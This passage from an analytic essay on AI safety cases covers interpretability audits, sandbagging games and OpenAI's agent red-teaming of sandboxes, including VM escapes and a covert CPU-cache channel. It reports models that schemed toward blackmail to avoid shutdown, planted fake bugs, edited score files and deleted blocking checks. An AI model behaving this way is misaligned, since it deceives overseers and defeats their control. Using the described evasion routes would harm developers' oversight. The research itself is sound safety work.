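In **steering**, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its behaviour. When Anthropic amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also remove a feature (ablation). These experiments can test whether a feature affects behaviour, which probes cannot do alone. A probe for deception might respond to something that only accompanies deception, such as an evasive tone. If removing a feature changes what the model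 does, the feature probably contributes to that behaviour.

### Finding something and finding nothing

All of these tools are better at showing that something is present in a model than at showing that it is absent. If a probe flags deception and a steering experiment confirms it, the finding is useful even if researchers understand little else about the model. If the probe flags nothing, the model may be honest or the probe may have missed the deception.

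Suppose a tool raises a false alarm on 1% of honest models. The table shows how much an alarm, or the lack of one, should change a reviewer's odds that a model is deceptive. It uses three invented rates at which the tool misses deceptive models.

| Deceptive models the tool misses | An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by | Silence multiplies the odds of honesty by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 20 |
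| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1 |

If more capable models are better at evading a tool that checks their internals for deception, an alarm remains fairly strong evidence of deception long after the lack of one has become almost no evidence of honesty. Safety cases usually rely on the lack of an alarm, because the developer wants to show that a model is not deceptive. They therefore need evidence that the tool misses very little deception, and that this will still be true for the next model. Without that evidence, the argument depends on a hidden inability premise, that the model cannot deceive people without setting off the tool.

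### Looking for planted flaws

Auditing games are one way to estimate how much a tool misses, because the people who planted the flaws know what there is to find. Amodei describes one in which a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several blue teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

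Blue teams can also wrongly suspect a benign model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game, led by researchers at AISI, in which the red team could design benign models to provoke false alarms. They say earlier blinded games, such as one by Marks and colleagues (2025), did not allow this. Their red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored worse on at least one test than they could have. The other three were benign, but one overused double negatives and another switched languages while reasoning. A blue team spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception.

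The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and judged only Cedar fit for release, but Cedar was a sandbagger. Cedar's wrong answers closely resembled those of a weaker model, so they looked like genuine mistakes. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better predictions. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

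In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It identified Cedar as a sandbagger because training on a single correct answer greatly improved Cedar's scores, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbaggers. Some of the benign models improved too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

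This fits the earlier proposal and a distinction Hubinger drew in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He thought tests of behaviour would probably be good enough for judging abilities but not for judging alignment. Training on correct answers penalises a model for underperforming, so a model that hides its abilities has difficulty continuing to do so. A model that only pretends to be well behaved already gives the answers that training rewards, so training has nothing to correct. Evidence from inside the model is therefore more useful for propensity arguments than for inability arguments, where developers can train the model on correct answers instead.

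The game had only four sandbaggers, including those in a simpler trial round, which is too few to measure how often a tool misses them. A tool that caught all four could still miss as many as 53% of similar models (at 95% confidence). To bring that figure below 5%, it would have to catch 59 in a row. The two main sandbaggers may also be unlike any that arise by accident, because the red team trained them directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think a model that sandbags for reasons of its own could be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts to resist detection.

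### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way to read some of the concepts that a model is using but has not written down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. It scores every token in the model's vocabulary:

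scores = U × normalise(J × h)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer. The matrix J describes how a small change in h would change the activations in the final layer, averaged over many positions in 1,000 varied texts. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text, which leaves the words that activations like h generally make the model more likely to say. U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. The researchers convert these scores to probabilities and read the most probable words.

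These concepts seem to form a small workspace that many parts of the model share. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but according to Anthropic it lost "higher-order cognitive functions". The workspace also holds only a little at a time. When a model read a list of 80 unrelated words, at any point the lens picked up only about six of the words it had already read.

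Gurnee and colleagues used the lens in a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens returned words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also returned "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test.

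The researchers ran six versions of this scenario 30 times each. In 71% of runs, the model mentioned in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words from its activations, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). Someone who had seen only the original 180 runs might have concluded that the true blackmail rate was below about 1.7%.

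Clymer and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment in 2024, in which researchers would strengthen a model's belief that it is safe to misbehave and see whether it does. In most of the altered runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour was not just a response to being tested. Removing the patterns may also have changed more than its awareness of the test, since a model probably uses the concept "fictional" for other purposes too. But the experiment did reveal a tendency to misbehave that the ordinary test had hidden, and developers need internal evidence of this kind as models get better at recognising tests.

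### Internal evidence in audits of Claude

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's audits of its own models. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model looked for a bug in some software, failed to find one, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens returned "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text contained any hint of deception. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens returned "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

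The system card for Opus 4.5, an earlier model, describes a case in which an auditor gave the model false search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in the field. While the model was reading the results, the lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Its answer alone would not have revealed why it ignored the results, but these words suggest that it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to control a model through text it is given to read.

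In the two cases from Opus 4.6, the model's actions already showed that something was wrong, so the lens mainly helped to explain them. These cases do not show how often the lens would miss scheming, or how often "fake" appears in harmless work. Two models with planted flaws provide a better test. The lens found signs of the flaws on ordinary prompts, where the models' behaviour did not reveal them. It returned "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code.

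Suppose a developer monitored a model's workspace for a year and never saw an alarming word. To conclude that the model had not been scheming, the developer would have to assume that it cannot scheme outside the workspace. But Gurnee and colleagues write that sufficiently automatic computations can take place outside the workspace, and that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might too. Monitoring written reasoning relies on a similar assumption, which Astra has already weakened, and a future model might likewise be able to do more outside its workspace.

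Training can also change what the workspace contains. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace. Removing these words undid most of the improvement, so they did affect behaviour in this model. A developer who cited such words as evidence about another model would need to repeat the removal experiment, because that model might have learned to have the words ready to say without their affecting its behaviour.

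### Whether anyone could prove a negative

Nanda (2025), who used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that people who rightly distrust behavioural tests have not been sceptical enough of interpretability. Interpretability tools contain errors and miss things even when a model is not trying to hide anything. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is thinking, so they cannot easily tell how much the tools miss. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would need to understand to rule out deception, and whether even 99.99% would be enough.

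If all but 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model were explained, a billion parameters would remain unexplained. Qwen2-1.5B, the small model from the compression experiment, can hold a conversation with about 1.5 billion. This makes it hard to dismiss the unexplained part of a larger model as too small to matter, although it does not show that deception could fit there.

One commenter on Nanda's post suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, the model might do useful work without the remaining 0.1%, and nobody would have to prove that part harmless. This is a clever reply because it removes anything unexplained instead of searching for deception, much as Kletz preferred removing a chemical to guarding it.

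Other commenters doubted that it would work. One wrote that the best explanations so far address only tiny parts of a model and account for only about 20–50% of those parts. Another pointed out that when a reconstruction is built from features, the features' exact values might carry unwanted information, and that many pieces that make sense individually could do something unexpected together. That commenter also thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that a superintelligent system could hide something in a part people thought they understood.

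Nanda still wants people to invest in interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose behavioural tests and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, only 4% of deceptive models get past both. If the same models tend to fool both, the figure could be as high as 20%. A probe can therefore be valuable even if it is no more accurate than the behavioural tests, as long as it misses different models.

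His own team has changed its priorities accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods it could check on safety-related tasks. He cited Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". But Nanda admits that research is hard to forecast, and that a large number of AI researchers might find something he cannot foresee.

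Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A scan that found most problems would be a great success by Amodei's standard but fall short of Nanda's, which he puts at perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A safety case for a model that could kill thousands of people needs something close to Nanda's standard, unless other evidence makes up the difference.

### More capable and larger models

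A more capable model might use concepts that people lack, which would affect each tool differently. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know what they are looking for. The Jacobian lens returns single tokens from the model's vocabulary, and already has trouble with concepts that take several words to express. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature nobody has a name for, but someone then has to work out whether it is dangerous. Steering might help, since researchers could amplify the feature and see what the model does, at least if they can recognise its effects.

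Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from training models against internal detectors because earlier work had shown that such training can teach a model to defeat the detectors.

It is much less clear whether the tools work better or worse as models grow. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3% of the total, and he expected larger models to be more complicated still. But interpretability has become more useful over time. Until about 2020, researchers mostly studied image models, where they could identify things like car wheel detectors. By 2026 they were reading signs of deception in Opus 4.6. Better AI systems can also help label features. Even so, the tools could be useful on every new model and still miss a growing share of what matters.

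An auditing game could test this. Researchers would plant the same flaws in models of several sizes from one family, and harmless oddities in models without the flaws. They would keep the detectors out of training, set each detector to the same false-alarm rate at every size, and compare the share of flawed models it missed. If the miss rate rose with size, finding no flaw would be weaker evidence of safety for larger models. A constant miss rate would suggest that S(c) is flat over the sizes tested, but would not show that it stays flat for larger models. If researchers had to build new detectors for each size to keep the miss rate down, the evidence would be renewed evidence, and they would have to plant and find flaws again in every new model.

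## Testing and defending with the models themselves

Developers who build new detectors for every model are renewing their safety evidence. People working without AI help would probably fall behind, because the systems they had to test would increasingly surpass them. But if the newest models do the testing, the tests might improve as fast as the models. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It says this will let monitoring, alignment and security measures scale with capability.

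OpenAI already uses AI models for part of this work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems sort almost all of its initial security alerts before a person sees them. Models also search its systems for flaws, configuration errors and excessive permissions. During training, small detectors read a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass any worrying activity to increasingly powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

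### What the argument assumes

Suppose a developer has its strongest model attack a sandbox, repairs every flaw the model finds, and repeats this until the attacks fail. To conclude that the sandbox will hold, the developer needs four premises:

1. The testing model is at least as good at finding ways out as the model the sandbox has to contain.
2. The testing model tries its hardest.
3. The developer repairs each flaw before another model uses it.
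4. The next model is not so much better that it finds flaws the tester missed.

Clymer and colleagues say a red team must be about as inventive as the system it stands in for, a requirement close to the first premise. Human red teams will find this requirement harder to meet as models improve. A developer can match a model's skill exactly by having a copy of the model attack its sandbox, and the copy will probably also have the same blind spots as the original.

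The chance of finding a flaw also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one in a million chance of finding a certain flaw. Testers who make 100,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it. If a training run involves 10 million tasks and the contained model looks for a way out in all of them, it will almost certainly find the flaw. If it looks in only one task in a thousand, its chance is about 1%. The testers therefore need to know roughly how often the model will look for a way out.

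The fourth premise is harder to support. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34, so Sol failed at least 52 of the challenges that Astra solved. If a sandbox's only flaws had been as difficult as those challenges, Sol would have found none of them, and the developer might have put Astra inside. The same gap in capability can open during a single training run, because the model may end the run more capable than any model that existed at the start. A developer could narrow the gap by pausing training at intervals and having the latest saved version attack a copy of the environment. This works if capability rises gradually between pauses.

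A new model may also be more inclined to look for a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the sandbox's limits, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that if a model searches its sandbox for a way to post on GitHub and finds no flaw, this is little comfort, because the search shows that something has already gone wrong and a smarter model may succeed.

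### OpenAI's autumn campaign

OpenAI tested its containment this way on a large scale after a model in training got out of its offline environment on 20 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes teams of agents whose goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including an unreleased cybersecurity version of Astra.

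OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and notes on possible weaknesses, and had them attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure. Some tests assumed that the inner defences had already failed, so an agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in control of its host machine, and tried to reach the internet. These advantages help with the first premise, because a tester with inside knowledge can stand in for a somewhat more capable model without it, though nobody knows how much more capable.

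The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need about 2,400 years to read 100 billion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape from virtual machines (simulated computers that keep programs apart). They also passed secrets between isolated machines through effects in their shared hardware. But in most of the tests of hidden communication, OpenAI either pointed the agents at a channel or gave them a method for using it, and most of the channels were slow. These tests showed that agents could use channels people had already thought of. The case for isolation depends on whether agents would find channels that nobody had listed, and the tests are weaker evidence about that.

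The agents found no route to the internet that was easy to exploit without being detected. OpenAI has made this kind of testing part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI has also reserved "substantial compute" to continue the tests. A safety case based on these tests covers models about as capable as the agents that ran them, so the developer has to renew it when a stronger model enters training.

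### How fast the repairs arrive

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install a fix. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives an example from the campaign. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that let attackers run their own code on some systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so people using the latest release still had the flaw for months. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI also sent fixes to other open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

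Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If a safety case relies on such fixes, someone needs to repeat the original attack to check that they work.

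Models can make repairs faster. Help Net Security reports that, according to OpenAI president Greg Brockman, ChatGPT Work found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and dealt with them in another hour. A personal website is much simpler than a research cluster, where a change to one service can break others. Speed is more urgent for defenders outside the leading companies. OpenAI says some models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability, so those defenders may have only a few months before attackers have similar tools.

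### When a stronger tester finds more flaws

OpenAI's agents found real flaws and OpenAI repaired them, which suggests that the method worked. But OpenAI had already hardened and attacked its research environments in August, and that work had not made them as secure as it needed. The new environment is probably safer than the old one, but how safe depends on how many flaws remain, which the number of repairs does not show.

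Engineers can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two testers' results. Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second tester found half of the flaws that the first one found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, for a total of about 30. Together the testers found 25, so about five remain.

This calculation assumes that the two testers search independently and that all the flaws are about equally hard to find. Neither assumption holds for copies of one model. If the first copy finds 20 flaws and the second finds 18 of the same ones, the calculation gives a total of 20, which suggests that none remain. A more capable model might then find ten more that neither copy could recognise. Agreement between copies is therefore good evidence that another copy will not get out, but poor evidence that a more capable model will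 not.

A developer could measure this directly by keeping an old version of its environment, with every flaw that the models of that time had found fixed, and letting each new model attack it. If new models regularly escaped from environments that the previous generation had failed to break, the developer should expect the current environment to fail against the next model. If they stopped escaping, the fourth premise would have some support, though one unusually large improvement in the models could still make it false.

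Tests of alignment have the same problem. After its models broke into real organisations during cyber tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside the permitted targets. The new tests should detect a repeat of the same failure, but they will detect a different kind only if someone has thought of it in advance.

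### A tester that holds back

A developer can run the attacks that a testing model reports to confirm that the flaws are real, but it is harder to confirm that the model reported every flaw it found. A misaligned tester might leave out a flaw that it, or a later model, could use. Astra has underperformed undetected when people told it to. A search that finds no flaws is therefore weaker evidence of safety if there is a real chance that the tester is holding back.

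Suppose a sandbox has a serious flaw. Let w be the probability that the tester would deliberately hide it, and m the probability that a tester trying its best would miss it. If the tester never reports a flaw that isn't there, the strength of "no flaw found" as evidence that there is none is

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w) × m)

The table gives S for some invented values.

| Chance the tester would hide a flaw (w) | Honest tester misses 10% | Honest tester misses 1% | Honest tester misses none |
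|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

However skilled the tester is, S can't exceed 1/w. To get stronger evidence, the developer needs better reasons to think the tester is honest, which requires a propensity argument. If more capable models are harder to read and better at recognising tests, w may rise while m falls, so a more skilled tester could provide weaker evidence.

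Developers can check whether a tester is withholding effort by planting flaws and counting how many it reports. But a capable tester might recognise the planted flaws and report those while hiding a real one. Developers could also reward the tester for each confirmed flaw, or use models from several companies, which have less in common and may be less likely to hide the same thing. An older, better understood model would be easier to trust, but it might not be capable enough to satisfy the first premise. AI-written proofs avoid this difficulty where they apply, because nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

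### Automated alignment researchers

Models might also help make other models better behaved, which would make it easier to trust models as testers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether models that already help develop their successors could also help align themselves. In August, Anthropic reported a larger test in which Claude worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Claude found changes to training that improved the relevant test scores for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities.

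Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on deception by measuring how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each one's method closed. Claude's method closed 85% of the gap and the researchers' closed 20%. For example, if a model originally gave honest answers on 60% of a test (an invented figure), Claude's method would raise this to 94% and the researchers' to 68%.

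Anthropic attributes Claude's result to repeated testing, and its paper says the comparison was with ideas from experienced researchers. If those researchers had fewer chances to test and revise their ideas, part of the difference reflects how many experiments each side ran, so it is not a reliable measure of research judgement. This may not matter much for renewing safety evidence, because a developer that can run thousands of useful experiments between one model and the next is better placed than one that can run ten, regardless of who has the better ideas.

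The bigger doubt is whether the scores measure alignment. Claude was improving scores on tests of behaviour, and a training method can raise such scores by teaching a model to recognise tests. Anthropic partly addressed this by trying the best methods on tests it had withheld from Claude, and with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with someone trying to make the model misbehave. The methods still improved scores, but these are also tests of behaviour, so they have the same weakness.

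The methods also worked on models more than four times larger than those Claude had used to develop them. This is encouraging, but the larger models may still have been weaker than Claude. A more relevant experiment would have a model devise methods for aligning a clearly more capable one. Researchers would plant flaws in the stronger model, then check whether the methods removed them or only hid them.

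### Relying on an AI adviser

Deference, the last of Clymer and colleagues' four categories, begins when a developer accepts a model's judgement about safety that nobody can check. This can happen gradually, without anyone deciding it should. OpenAI's staff make the high-impact security decisions, but if models sort the alerts first, staff mostly see the ones the models pass on. If models dismiss 100,000 alerts and ten of those are important, staff who recheck a random 1% have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten.

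If an AI adviser has correctly judged hundreds of cases that people later checked, its record shows competence and gives them good reason to trust it on similar cases. But a misaligned adviser would also have an incentive to judge those cases correctly, to gain people's trust. Its record is therefore much weaker evidence about a question nobody can check, such as whether its successor is safe to release. People need a separate argument that the adviser is honest even when it can tell that a lie won't be caught, which is the same propensity argument they wanted its help to make.

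The risk of trusting a model's judgment grows when each model approves the next. If each approval independently had a 99% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right about 90% of the time. But the approvals may not be independent. A misaligned model might approve a successor that shares its aims, which would then do the same, so later approvals would not correct the mistake. Developers can stop such errors from carrying forward by asking a model for something they can check without trusting it, such as a working attack or a proof that a small program can verify. Nobody yet knows what a model could provide to let people check its judgment of its successor in this way.

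## Building a safety case on these sources

Until someone finds a way to check a model's judgement of its successor, developers have to build safety cases from evidence that people can check for themselves. They usually combine several arguments, so that the case still holds if one fails. This protects well against unrelated mistakes but poorly against a rise in capability that defeats all the arguments at once. Isolation, hardware limits and proofs add most to a safety case if they would still hold after such a rise.

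### One change that defeats three arguments

Suppose a safety case combines an inability argument, a safeguard argument and a propensity argument. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, so the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of a capability jump, meaning that the model is much more capable than the developer believes, and that a jump defeats all three arguments. The chance that all three fail is then

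0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%. The jump accounts for nearly all of this. The table shows how the result changes if the developer improves the case in different ways.

| Safety case | Chance that every argument fails |
|---|---|
| The three usual arguments | 5.1% |
| The same three, each only 5% likely to fail without a jump | 5.0% |
| The three plus a fourth that a jump also defeats | 5.0% |
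| The three plus a source that fails 10% of the time, jump or no jump | 0.5% |
| The three plus a source that fails 10% of the time without a jump and 50% after one | 2.5% |

Adding more evidence of the usual kind, which weakens as models become more capable, barely reduces the chance that all the sources fail together. Adding one source that holds up after a jump in capability makes this ten times less likely, and even a source that fails half the time after such a jump halves the chance.

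These are the chances that the case no longer supports its claim. The chance of a catastrophe may be much lower, because a model might behave well even after its developers have lost their evidence that it will.

A developer could roughly estimate how often jumps happen by letting each new model attack environments that the previous generation could not break. But nobody can yet measure how often the fourth source would fail after a jump, because the test requires a model that does not exist. The difference between 0.5% and 2.5% depends entirely on this failure rate, so the developer has to argue for its estimate from the source's premises.

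The fourth source also has to cover the harm in the claim. Suppose it fails 10% of the time, whether or not there is a jump, but there is a 40% chance that the harm would come by a route it does not cover. The chance of joint failure is then about 2.3%, so a reliable but narrow source can be worth about as much as a broad one that often fails after a jump.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

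On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars:

- **Alignment training.** Developers avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks. They also track how often it recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which work must stop. The programs that grade the model do not see its chain of thought, because a model that gets rewards for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide things from monitors.
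- **Containment.** Versions of the model saved during training attack the sandbox and the systems around it, along with every service the model could touch, including the stored copy of the web.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call, and can pause a training run automatically.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also say that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. Those in charge of a run should be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it might also tempt them to call an incident minor.

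Alignment training supports a propensity argument, while containment and monitoring support a safeguard argument. All three could weaken as models become more capable. An exception is write-once storage, which OpenAI advises using for transcripts of agents' activity. If the storage works as designed, a model cannot edit the record of what it did, however capable it is. The record helps investigators after an incident but does not prevent one.

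*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room gives each job an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses the request, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

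Like cutting the power, Control Room can stop a model of any capability, but only if every copy of the model runs through it and something triggers the stop in time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continuously checks for models running outside the system, and that another model monitors training for problems and can trigger a stop. Stopping a model in time therefore depends on the model in training being unable to deceive the one monitoring it.

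### From containment to alignment

OpenAI's November account describes a shift from containment towards alignment as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The model must pass a safety review before each move.

This order makes sense because a developer should not rely on a model's good behaviour before it has evidence of that behaviour. But the order removes the fourth source when many more people become exposed to the model. In the invented example, containment might reduce joint failure to between 0.5% and 2.5% during training, but the figure would return to about 5.1% on release.

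Moving in stages can offset some of this because, while staff use the model, the developer may discover abilities that its tests missed. If that halved the chance of an unnoticed jump, the chance of joint failure would fall to about 2.6%. The benefit would be much smaller if the model hid its abilities from both staff and testers.

In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it ran smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The smaller runs could reveal problems cheaply. But to apply their results to the large run, OpenAI would have to assume that the extra training does not itself cause an abrupt change in the model.

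### Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap

Anthropic makes its case in public risk reports. Version 3 of its scaling policy commits it to publishing one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. For misaligned models used in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines all three of the usual arguments:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm without people noticing.
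- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts.

Anthropic thinks that if a model had severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment, its safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The overall case therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. That claim is based partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, which would be a poor guide after a jump in capability.

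The report acknowledges this danger. Its listed limitations include that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change in both would be the jump in the invented example. METR questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

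The risk report also lists weight security and sandboxing among the measures for blocking harmful actions. Anthropic's plans to strengthen such measures are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. One of the roadmap's original goals was to start "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security, and Anthropic had begun two by April 2026. GovAI notes that Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "no hard commitments", though it also says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

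Anthropic has been quicker to produce renewed evidence. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met a goal it had set for January 2027. The goal was an automated system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic can presumably run this system again on each new model. By contrast, its isolated working environments are still prototypes.

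In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the policy leaves too much to Anthropic's own judgement, because the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July does provide for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. They could check whether an argument is sound, but this would be easier if Anthropic had stated in advance what would make the argument fail.

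### External limits or propensity as the main support

Neither company proposes to justify releasing a frontier model mainly by external limits. ARIA's plan for gatekeepers, since abandoned, would have relied mainly on formal guarantees. A safety case of this kind still looks feasible for narrow uses.

Suppose a model adjusts the cooling of a warehouse, and its only output is a temperature setting. A verified program on a separate computer replaces any setting below 2 degrees or above 8 degrees with the nearest permitted one. If the safety case claims only that a wrong setting won't spoil the stock, and engineers have checked that the permitted range is safe for the stock, the case needs no evidence about the model's abilities or intentions. It still needs evidence that the cooling system follows the settings and that the model has no other connection to the warehouse.

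A safety case for wide use is much harder to build, because external limits would stop a general assistant from doing things people want, such as writing to strangers and spending money. If these actions are allowed, whether the assistant does harm through them depends partly on what it chooses to do. This is the best reason to think that only propensity arguments can support the wide use of highly capable systems. It also fits OpenAI's decision to treat alignment as the main protection for Astra.

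Propensity evidence can stop a release. In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These results were useful because the model failed. If a later model passes the same tests, OpenAI will have to work out whether it behaves better or has become better at recognising when it is being tested.

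OpenAI says that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*. One of its methods for measuring alignment is to have AI agents try to draw bad behaviour out of a model. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their work, and inventing substitute data without telling the user. This method cannot show how often models do these things in real use.

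According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. On 30 November they therefore proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather "never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

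A limit on capability would help both kinds of case, because evidence valid up to some level would stay valid if no model passed that level. The limit would require every leading developer to comply, and OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce it.

Without such a limit, a safety case for a widely used system will probably have to rely on an argument about the model's propensities to address any harm that can pass through its open channels. External limits still reduce how much that argument has to cover and how much damage a mistake in it does. For example, a developer can let an assistant send email while keeping its weights on protected servers and giving it no access to the systems that monitor it.

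### What the case should record

For each source, a safety case should state which harm the source covers, what the model must be unable to do for the evidence to hold, and what would prompt the developer to review the case. If the evidence depends on an unstated assumption that the model cannot do something, writing it down lets a reviewer test it. The table is a sketch for a company that trains a coding model in a data centre without live internet access.

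| Source | Harm it covers | What the model must be unable to do | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|---|
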